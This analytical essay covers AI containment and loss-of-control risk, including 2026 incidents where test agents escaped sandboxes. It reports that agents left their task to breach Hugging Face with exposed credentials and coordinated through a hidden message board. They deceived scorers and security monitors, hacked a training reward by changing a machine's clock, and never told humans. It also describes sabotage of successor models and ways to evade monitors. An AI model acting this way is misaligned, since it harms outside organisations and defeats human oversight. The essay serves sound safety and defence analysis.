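An agent inside an AI company may already have access to much of what an escaped agent would have to steal or buy, including computing power, other agents and the code for the next model. The agent would keep this access even if the whole company were cut off from the internet.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment (*Progress Report*, 2026). That doesn't mean any agent had done so, or that such a deployment could have survived a serious attempt to remove it. But the conclusion concerns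 systems already in use, while most of the replication evidence comes from laboratories.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* classifies possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. Sabotage can happen without one. Suppose a company asks an agent to write safety tests for its next model, and the agent writes tests that miss a fault it would like that model to have. The agent has stayed within its assigned job and used only its assigned computers. If the tests pass review, the company itself trains the faulty model, pays for the computing and connects the model to customers.

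An AI could sabotage its successor if it had a harmful aim and a lapse in checking let the change through. The company developing them would provide everything else it needed. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a 2024 post by an Anthropic researcher, treats roughly human ability as enough for catastrophic sabotage. The AI wouldn't have to keep learning, because the change would be in the successor. Stored memory would help it carry out a plan over months, but it might need only an afternoon to insert one well-placed fault.

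It would help to isolate agents only from the code, data and computers used to train and test new models. But companies want agents for exactly this work. If Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, as the company reported in September 2026, keeping it away from the next model would be expensive. Independent review of the agents' work is therefore a more realistic defence than cutting off their access altogether.

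The risk has probably grown. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the danger of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed that claim. METR's 2026 finding is more worrying, though it concerned newer models and a different question, since an agent may be able to start a rogue deployment and still have little chance of causing a catastrophe with it.

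### When people carry out the answers

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book warns against building superhuman AI, argue that isolation would fail even if nothing ever crossed the network boundary. They make the case in If Anyone Builds It's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, and it comes to this:

1. People build an AI far more capable than themselves to achieve what they can't, such as inventing a new technology.
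2. If the AI is isolated, it achieves this only when people act on its answers.
3. Those people won't fully understand what they are doing.
4. Any channel that lets the AI do great good also lets it do great harm.
5. So an isolated AI is either useless or unsafe.

They imagine that only one person, Alice, may talk to the AI. If she builds what it designs, it can act on the world through her. Yudkowsky's chat games were about persuading a gatekeeper to release an AI, but here Alice doesn't have to break any rule and can do her job exactly as her employer intended. The scenario also works with a frozen AI, though one with memory could learn which explanations satisfy her.

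The argument depends mostly on the claim that Alice can't understand what she is doing. People can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and the clerk can compare the accountant's payments with the invoices.

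Much of what Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind is harder to check. A two-year trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure, but not what it does in the tenth year. They compare confirming that a superhuman AI's invention does only what it should to understanding a machine built by aliens who have reason to deceive us. This seems right for inventions that no human could follow, but humans can follow a great deal of valuable work, including most accounting.

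People can also restrict the form of the answers, for example to yes or no. Twenty such answers can select one of about a million (2²⁰) combinations, but people choose every question. A design of 10,000 tokens, at up to 17 bits each, can hold up to 170,000 bits and may include thousands of decisions that nobody thought to ask about. Yes-or-no answers are safer because people supply most of the plan themselves, but they are less useful for the same reason. They can still steer people in a bad direction over many rounds, especially if nobody compares them with results.

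A slow channel limits some kinds of damage. If the clerk types in at most 40 payments a day, none above £500, a hostile accountant can misdirect no more than £20,000 before she sees the next day's bank statement. The limit works because each payment is small. It wouldn't help against a harmful chip design that manufacturers then put into every phone, because that would take only one answer.

I think the strongest reply is that isolation can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make an AI safe. If Alice is the AI's only channel to the outside world, it can't copy itself to a thousand machines overnight. A harmful plan would have to get past other people's review and then work with little chance of correction, because the AI learns about events only from what Alice tells it. Her employer can also have a second person read every exchange, and give neither of them the authority to connect the machine.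 Soares and Yudkowsky are right that disaster is still possible with these precautions, but it would be much harder for an isolated AI to cause one than for a connected agent.

The precautions depend on people who can still judge for themselves. AISI found in 2025 that larger models were better at changing people's political views, and that training a model to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In a separate experiment, however, people who researched political issues with AI ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet themselves. How the public responds to political discussion is weak evidence of how trained reviewers would respond to an AI, but the results are still a reason to have reviewers test an answer themselves before they read the AI's arguments for it.

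Like Sotala, Soares and Yudkowsky mainly expect that commercial pressure will stop developers from isolating advanced AI at all.

### Decisions handed over on purpose

People could also lose control to systems that work as intended. Suppose the accountant has no hidden aim and keeps excellent books. The owner first lets it pay bills, then set customers' credit limits, then choose suppliers. The clerk leaves, and he doesn't replace her. Five years later nobody at the firm can run the payroll, and every competitor has a similar system that decides in seconds. The owner can still switch off his system, but the firm might not survive a month without it.

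In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described the same process across a whole society and called it gradual disempowerment. They argued that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over the work.

This scenario skips most of the steps, because it needs no harmful aim, no unobserved moment and no secret copies. Owners pay for the computing power, and they resist switching the systems off because they depend on them. The scenario doesn't strictly need a connection either. If the clerk types in the isolated accountant's payments without reading them, the system is already deciding whom the firm pays. A connection speeds up the process by removing the need for a clerk. Continual learning deepens the dependence because more of the firm's knowledge ends up inside the system, though a new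 clerk could recover some of it from readable notes.

The available evidence covers only the beginning of such a process. AISI classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI agents use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new interfaces let agents carry out transactions, such as trades and transfers, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI counted the interfaces developers had published but did not measure whether anyone used them, and the figures can't show whether firms could take those decisions back.

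Whether this scenario belongs with the others is debatable. The changes happen in the open and are easy to reverse at first, so owners and lawmakers have more time to respond than they would with an escaped agent. But each change looks like an improvement, so there may be no incident to prompt anyone to act. Isolation is a poor remedy because by the time the owner wants to disconnect the accountant, the firm can't pay its staff without it.

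## What happened in 2026 when agents crossed their network limits

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. More cases followed. The limits failed in different ways. OpenAI had isolated its agents, and they got out. Anthropic's tests were meant to be isolated, but somebody had set them up wrongly. In other cases the agents had access from the start and used it for things nobody had approved. A stronger barrier would help only when agents break out of isolation, as OpenAI's did.

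### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet, and the agents weren't supposed to communicate with one another. But they could fetch software from an internal package store, because some of the work required it. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

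The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. Some of the 898 tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the package store on 8 July. Other agents found it and replied. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

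Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the programs. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would read their records and disqualify any flag obtained this way. They spent the next few days trying to deceive that scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

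Some of them hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package store, and on 10 July one found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed. The next day hundreds of agents stopped other work to join, and about 700 took part in total. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network, and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

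With that level of access, the agents could have done much more damage. One agent tried to change a private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. Another noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, though its agents had also misused other people's accounts on outside services. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

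### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their limits for weeks, and people at the company had seen some of it.

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No effective response |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the package store to communicate and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
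| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the store unavailable, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the store, fixed the known flaws and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Traced it to the test, linked it to Hugging Face and began containment |

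Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says this happened because the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered. The company made its own public announcement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

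By then the attack had been over for a week, and OpenAI had not ended it deliberately. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The agents were active inside OpenAI for longer. On 19 July some of them gained administrator control over part of the company's research computing, which finally set off the alert. The isolation had therefore failed to stop the agents from reaching either the outside world or the systems that were supposed to contain them.

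### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks so that they could cheat. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer. They had an AI model examine the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model could tag an agent with several motives, and it tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%.

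The investigators didn't have time to check these tags properly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced the tags, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though they say it removed nothing important without acknowledgement. The tags are still good enough to support the broad conclusion, shared by OpenAI and the investigators, that the agents were trying to pass the test. Neither found a plan to gain power or hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, also told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

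Many of the agents, however, recognized in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none that did so.

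Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, which is odd for a system that optimises only for a high score. This behaviour may come from training, since OpenAI had rewarded these models for working well in teams, but its origin was outside the scope of the investigation.

The agents often tried to deceive automated security checks and the scorer they imagined, but they rarely tried to deceive people, and those attempts were weak. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised, all of them small tests of the technique. This is somewhat reassuring, but a technique that can fool an automatic scorer might also fool an automatic monitor.

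### Notes on the board and lessons in the weights

The July runs were tests, which measure a model without training it, so the weights did not change during the attack. The group still learned, using its board as a shared memory like the one in the earlier example of a hundred frozen agents, but on a much larger scale.

About ten hours after the first agent started the board, when its budget was running low, a second agent arrived with the same task and much more time. The first agent posted a file of its findings. The second read it, skipped the work already done and went on to direct hundreds of others. Agents also shared tools, reported failed experiments so that nobody would repeat them, and invented mailboxes and signatures to keep their messages in order. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with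 a very long run.

OpenAI accidentally wiped the board when it rebuilt the package store on 6 July. Wiping the board is the obvious way to undo such learning, but two days later the agents had a new one, built by a different method.

Earlier training may explain why the agents recovered so fast. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet. In some of those training runs, agents left notes in shared systems as external memory, other agents found them, and training reinforced this kind of cooperation. The habit of leaving notes was in the model's weights, so it remained after the group's notes were gone. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the agents quicker to think of a new board in July.

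Other habits grew in the same way. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and this sort of probing both increased during a training run. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases rose sharply. WebGPT had warned in 2021 that training could reinforce misuse of access in this way.

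All of this happened in training, not while the model was doing real work, so it was not continual learning in the sense used here. But it is the best evidence so far that combining learning with access is worse than having either alone. Access gave the agents something to exploit, and training on the reward made later versions look for it. A system that kept learning from rewards in deployment, with similar access, could pick up such habits long after its last safety test.

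On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator control. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to clear out everything the earlier agents left behind, because freezing each model would not have stopped it.

### The training run of 20 September

In September, as in May, an agent crossed its network limits during a training run. A research model took advantage of a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that it used the access to put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it had contained the incident. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*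 gives the date as 2 September, which has probably lost a zero.)

This event was much smaller than July's but is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had spent August strengthening its isolation and monitoring and the model still found a gap. The case also shows that there is no sharp line between a barrier that fails and one that somebody set up badly. OpenAI intended to isolate the model but made a mistake, which the model found and used.

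### Tests with a door left open

Anthropic's cases are more clearly due to human error. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured tests, run with the security company Irregular.

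An agent in such a test may not know that it has left the exercise. If testers tell it to attack a practice company and the network also leads to a real one, it can do serious harm while following its instructions as it understands them. This doesn't explain what OpenAI's agents did in July, since they had written down that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Misconfigured tests are therefore weaker evidence of misaligned aims, but just as relevant to whether isolation works. An organisation that believes its system is isolated will let the system do things it would never allow on an open network. Anthropic's earliest tests of this kind were in April, and it took about three months to tell the public that it had been wrong to believe they were isolated.

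These incidents are easy to count twice because several involve the same testers. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

### Access that agents misused

An agent that already has a connection can take unsanctioned actions without any barrier failing. The institute examined 122 runs of this sort and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. About 8% of runs were affected, though with a sample this size the underlying rate could plausibly be from 5% to 14%. The affected runs averaged nearly two such actions each, so a run that goes wrong once may be likely to go wrong again. The 8% rate can't be applied to ordinary office work, but unsanctioned actions in 10 runs show that this wasn't a single freak event.

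OpenAI's report describes clearer examples from May, when the company gave some agents in training access to the web through a controlled gateway. One agent couldn't find a file it needed, so it tried to get the file from Hugging Face with a user's credentials that were already exposed online. Later that month, other agents used six exposed credentials to create a repository on the site and set up a small program there that relayed their requests elsewhere. OpenAI found no link between this and the July attack.

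In this case, the agents had permission to look things up, and they gained the ability to change things by using credentials that other people had left exposed. A developer can't rule this out by restricting the agent's own accounts. Suppose the AI accountant may read any public website but has no password for the bank. If an employee has posted one online, the accountant may be able to find it, and the sandbox will help only if it also blocks the payment.

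Products that act for consumers, such as Meta's Muse, depend on this kind of access, so in one respect these cases are more relevant to the public than the July attack. They are less relevant in other ways, because the agents were in training or being tested, and most lacked the approval steps that a product would have.

### Was control lost?

The July attack included several of the steps towards loss of control described earlier. The agents had a chance to act unobserved, reached well beyond their assigned computers, and used other people's accounts and machines. They also created administrator accounts for themselves inside OpenAI, which could have helped them stay there.

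Nobody has reported that the agents took steps that would have made them hard to stop, such as copying their weights or running themselves on computers outside OpenAI. The coordinators did not continue after their runs ended on 12 July. Some of the agents that lost access to Hugging Face the next day waited for it to come back. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, its staff closed 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had made, and by 25 July had stopped all use and training of the research model. People regained control within days, so by the definition used here this was a serious breach and not a loss of control.

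OpenAI calls the attack an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also notes that the agents ran without the protections its customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments after the attack, agents using the standard instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

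This is a fair point about the products, but a weaker excuse for the tests. The filters that OpenAI had turned off would have flagged ExploitGym as dangerous, so any company that wants to measure a model's hacking ability has to turn such filters off. The protections that mattered most in July, isolation and monitoring, were switched on and failed. The trouble also started outside hacking tests. The first attempt OpenAI describes to break out through the package store came on 8 May, from an agent that was trying to fill in a spreadsheet and couldn't open the linked files.

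The effect of a hundredfold reduction also depends on the number of agents. If it had applied equally to all participants, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents might not have managed the attack, which relied heavily on the work of hundreds, but it took only one agent to start the board and one to find the credentials.

The attack was also not stopped very quickly. Containment came on 20 July, 12 days after the first successful contact with the internet and nearly eight weeks after the first forbidden access that staff noticed in May. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI designed the monitoring after learning what to look for. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, this was a major warning shot and might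 be the last.

The agents were never physically isolated. They were on the rung of approved destinations, with a connection to one service that could itself reach the internet, and they got out through that service. OpenAI had left the route open because agents without software packages would have been less useful. The attack is therefore strong evidence against trusting a short list of approved connections, at least for agents that are good at hacking, but it is little evidence about a machine with no connection at all.

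### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI first stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. When work restarted, new rules required AI monitors to watch all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though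 the attack had made them more urgent.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside security tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Fortune observed that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and now seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety. That is a reason to examine the terms of a pause as well as the announcement.

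OpenAI's second pause, after the September incident, was broader. The company stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly. The pause was also short, with reinforcement learning and internal use both resuming on 1 October. The main condition was that frontier models are now trained without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes building an "offline world" for the models, with several independent layers of isolation around it.

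Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI says it fixed them. This is a better test than a human review of the plans because the attackers resemble the systems the barrier has to contain, but it can't show that the barrier would contain a more capable model.

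On 22 October two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, reported further flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents.

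## Weighing usefulness against risk for each combination of learning and access

When OpenAI restarted training in October 2026, it let its models keep learning but cut off their internet access. A wholesaler buying an AI accountant could choose the same combination, or internet access without continued learning, or both, or neither.

### Four systems compared

In this table, a system with fixed weights also keeps no notes, so it is frozen. A system that learns may change its notes, its software or its weights. The third column uses the seven steps towards loss of control described earlier.

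| System | Work it can do | Steps it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, isolated | Mathematics, analysis, most programming, bookkeeping with a clerk's help | A harmful aim from training and an unobserved moment; the others need people's help | GPT-4 on a US intelligence network |
| Fixed weights, online | The same, plus payments, bookings and work with current facts | All seven, but each session starts from the same state | OpenAI's Codex with internet access switched on |
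| Learning, isolated | Long projects and work that depends on one firm's habits, as long as people carry out the results | A harmful aim, which may now develop on the job, and unobserved moments it can learn to predict; the others need people's help | OpenAI's training runs since October 2026 |
| Learning, online | In principle, whole jobs such as the clerk's | All seven, with aims, plans and skills that can build up over months | An OpenClaw agent that edits its own files |

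An online connection makes several steps toward loss of control possible, while learning only makes some of them easier. If the owner must choose between the two, an isolated AI accountant that learns is therefore probably safer than an online one that doesn't, though a clerk will still have to enter the payments by hand. This ranking doesn't hold inside an AI company, where an isolated agent may already have computing power and access to the next model.

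Devotion AI Labs, a start-up, is developing something close to an isolated system that learns. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a model that continuously learns a firm's procedures and its employees' unwritten expertise. The model uses what it learns to improve each request before passing it to a large general model. The system runs in the firm's own computing environment, but it would be isolated only if the large model also ran there and the environment had no outside connection.

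The large model's weights don't have to change, so it stays as its developer tested it. This is only partly reassuring, because notes alone can weaken an agent's refusals. Tech.eu cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives in which 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings. Devotion says this is because AI systems never learn how a particular firm works. The survey is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the systems make too many mistakes.

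### How learning and access reinforce each other

An internet connection gives a learning system more to learn from, including things it shouldn't learn. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. A frozen agent loses those instructions when the session ends, but an agent that copies them into its notes may follow them for months.

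Suppose the accountant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of reading a page that corrupts it. If it is frozen and starts a new session every morning, it will be corrupted on 0.1% of days. If it keeps notes and nobody cleans them, the chance that it is corrupted by the end of a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31

or 31%. If the clerk restores a clean set of notes every 30 days, the accountant will be corrupted on about 1.5% of days, which is still 15 times the frozen system's rate. It will also lose whatever useful lessons it wrote down in between.

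Material can create risk without being malicious. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that agents that learn in deployment could find out about the latest safeguards and learn to get around them.

An agent that sees how a monitor scores its work and learns from the scores is in effect training to get past the monitor. The developer can hide the scores, but an agent doing accounting, for example, may still notice which payments never arrive and infer what the monitor blocked. If the monitor is another copy of the agent and both can read an opaque shared memory, they might use it to agree on a signal for which actions to let through. If the monitor can't read the memory, it has less information than the agent it is checking.

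Learning should also help an agent use its connection better, by remembering which sites are reliable or how a difficult form works, but the measured benefit is often small. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared plain web agents with agents that stored skills or memories as they worked. The agents with these modules often used more tokens without a matching gain in success. On one set of 33 types of task, a plain agent did about as well as the best memory method and used fewer tokens. These were short tasks on test websites, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains for an agent that works at one firm for six months.

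Learning and online access also multiply each other's risks. Suppose a disaster needs both a harmful aim and the means to act on it. With invented numbers, learning might raise the chance of a harmful aim from 1% to 3%, and online access might raise from 2% to 20% the chance that a system with such an aim causes a disaster.

| | Isolated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1% × 2% = 0.02% | 1% × 20% = 0.2% |
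| Learning | 3% × 2% = 0.06% | 3% × 20% = 0.6% |

Learning adds 0.04 percentage points to the risk from an isolated system, but 0.4 points to the risk from a connected one. Learning would instead reduce the risk if it corrected more faults than it created. If it halved the chance of a harmful aim, it would cut the risk by 0.01 points offline and 0.1 points online. Developers therefore gain most from reliably correcting a connected system, and have most reason to keep it frozen if they can't.

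### The case for a weaker model with more access

A developer could reduce the risk from a capable model by isolating it or by using a less capable one instead. In the 2022 discussion about WebGPT, Paul Christiano preferred using a less capable model and giving it more access to make up for its weakness. He wanted the most usefulness at the least risk of catastrophe.

We can write k for a model's capability and a for its access. Both affect its usefulness, U, and its risk, R. For a fixed amount of usefulness U₀, the problem is to choose k and a so as to

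minimise R(k, a) subject to U(k, a) = U₀

Suppose two versions of the accountant would each save the firm 30 hours of work a week. One is a weaker model that can use the bank's website. The other is a stronger model that is isolated but makes up for it by finding savings the weaker one would miss. All the percentages are invented.

| | Weaker, connected | Stronger, isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved each week | 30 | 30 |
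| Chance of a harmful aim that tests miss | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that a system with such an aim causes a disaster | 1% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Here the weaker, connected accountant is ten times safer than the stronger, isolated one. Suppose the stronger system, if it had a harmful aim, would have a 4% chance of causing a disaster when connected, so that isolation halves the chance to 2%. If isolation instead cut it to 0.1%, the stronger system's overall risk would be 0.005%, half that of the weaker one. The two systems are equally risky when isolation cuts the chance to 0.2%, so isolation has to prevent 95% of the disasters the stronger system could otherwise cause to make it as safe as the weaker one.

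The answer therefore depends mainly on how well isolation works against a strong model. If isolation would rarely stop such a model from causing a catastrophe, as Christiano thought, he is right to prefer the weaker model. But that assumption is much more plausible for some disasters than for others. Physical isolation might well prevent 95% of cases in which an agent copies itself across the internet, but it would prevent far fewer of those in which people build something harmful that the AI designed.

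The comparison also assumes that capability and access can substitute for each other. They partly can for the accountant, but more access won't help a weak model prove a hard theorem, and an isolated model can't pay a bill by itself, however capable it is.

One participant in the 2022 discussion objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Developers might prefer a system that knows a great deal about its task and very little about the rest of the world, and isolation helps keep it ignorant. This makes a strong isolated model safer than its general ability suggests. The argument is stronger for narrow work such as protein design than for accounting, which requires some knowledge of how people and companies behave.

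Christiano's choice of a weak model with a connection is also hard to maintain over time. Suppose the owner of a firm gives a weak AI accountant access to the bank, and a year later the supplier replaces the model with a much stronger one. The firm now relies on that access, so nobody is likely to remove it. Continual learning could also make the model stronger without any replacement. The argument therefore works only if the developer or owner reviews a system's access every time its capability rises.

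### Partial access and its costs

Most buyers can choose something between full internet access and none. For example, a system can do research offline if it has a stored copy of the material it needs. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that a small group can run on its own computers. In one test, the assistant answered questions both with outgoing internet requests allowed and with them blocked.

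| Model | Seconds per question, requests allowed | Seconds per question, requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 157.3 | 96.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29.3 | 21.3 |

Blocking the connection made the assistant faster, though speed doesn't measure the quality of its answers. The need for the web also varied between models. Gpt-oss-20b searched the web for only 17 of the 199 questions, while the two Qwen models made more than 300 searches each. When the network refused their requests, the models kept trying to search because they were still instructed to. These attempts do no harm as long as the network enforces the block without relying on the model's cooperation.

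Limiting an AI to a list of approved destinations reduces its usefulness only a little if the work is predictable, but somebody has to maintain the barrier that enforces the list. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own agents, when they attacked its defences, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services. OpenAI says they found no easy route that would also have hidden them from its monitors. According to The Straits Times, one of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool whose developers had corrected the cause in February without knowing that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. A company that relies on such barriers has to keep searching for flaws like this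 one.

Requiring human approval reduces an agent's usefulness most when the agent acts on the outside world. *ClawGuard* (2026) tested a security layer around OpenClaw that identifies actions needing a person's approval. The tests covered 812 browser tasks, along with software engineering and operating a computer. They compared several conditions, including refusing every such request and allowing up to three approvals per task, and the agents kept most of their usefulness overall. The losses were mainly in the web tasks, because even harmless work on the web involves many actions that could affect outsiders. For the accountant, requiring approval would probably delay payments but barely affect bookkeeping.

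Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent, or anyone who steals them, has access. In the experiments of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), models could delete data only with a token that expired after 300 seconds. The token expired too early in at most 2 of the 50 legitimate attempts for each model and setting, and only because a few calls to the models stalled for about ten minutes. This is a small drawback, and quick expiry would make the old credentials that agents found online in 2026 much less useful. But an agent can still misuse a credential before it expires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. The accountant's token should therefore permit only one payment to one haulier, up to the amount of the bill, and expire soon afterwards.

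### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of access instead of each kind separately. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes input from sources that nobody has reason to trust.
- B: it can use sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

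An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The AI accountant needs all three because it reads invoices from strangers (A), sees the firm's books (B) and pays bills (C). The owner could remove A by restricting it to invoices from known suppliers, and limit C by having the clerk approve every payment. Without access to the books, it would be useless as an accountant.

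Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. The accountant could look up new tax rules, then lose its outside connection before it gets access to the books. The rules might contain a malicious instruction, but the accountant could no longer send the books to anyone.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it fails if users approve warnings without reading them. It also suits background work poorly, because that work is meant to run without stopping for approval. Continual learning adds another difficulty, because the rule applies to each session separately. If the accountant reads a malicious invoice on Monday and writes its instructions into a note, it may follow them on Tuesday in a session with access to the bank, even though neither session broke the rule. The owner would have to treat such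 notes as untrusted input too.

The rule is meant to stop attackers from taking over an agent, so it offers less protection against an agent with a harmful aim of its own. One of Meta's examples is a programming agent that can read and change a company's production systems but receives only trusted input. This agent satisfies the rule, but it would still have everything it needs to sabotage those systems.

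Other designs apply a similar idea within one agent. In CaMeL, one model plans from the user's request, while another reads untrusted text but can't use tools. A program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before the agent acts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that this stops nearly all prompt injections in a standard test while keeping task performance comparable. CaMeL's inventors reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

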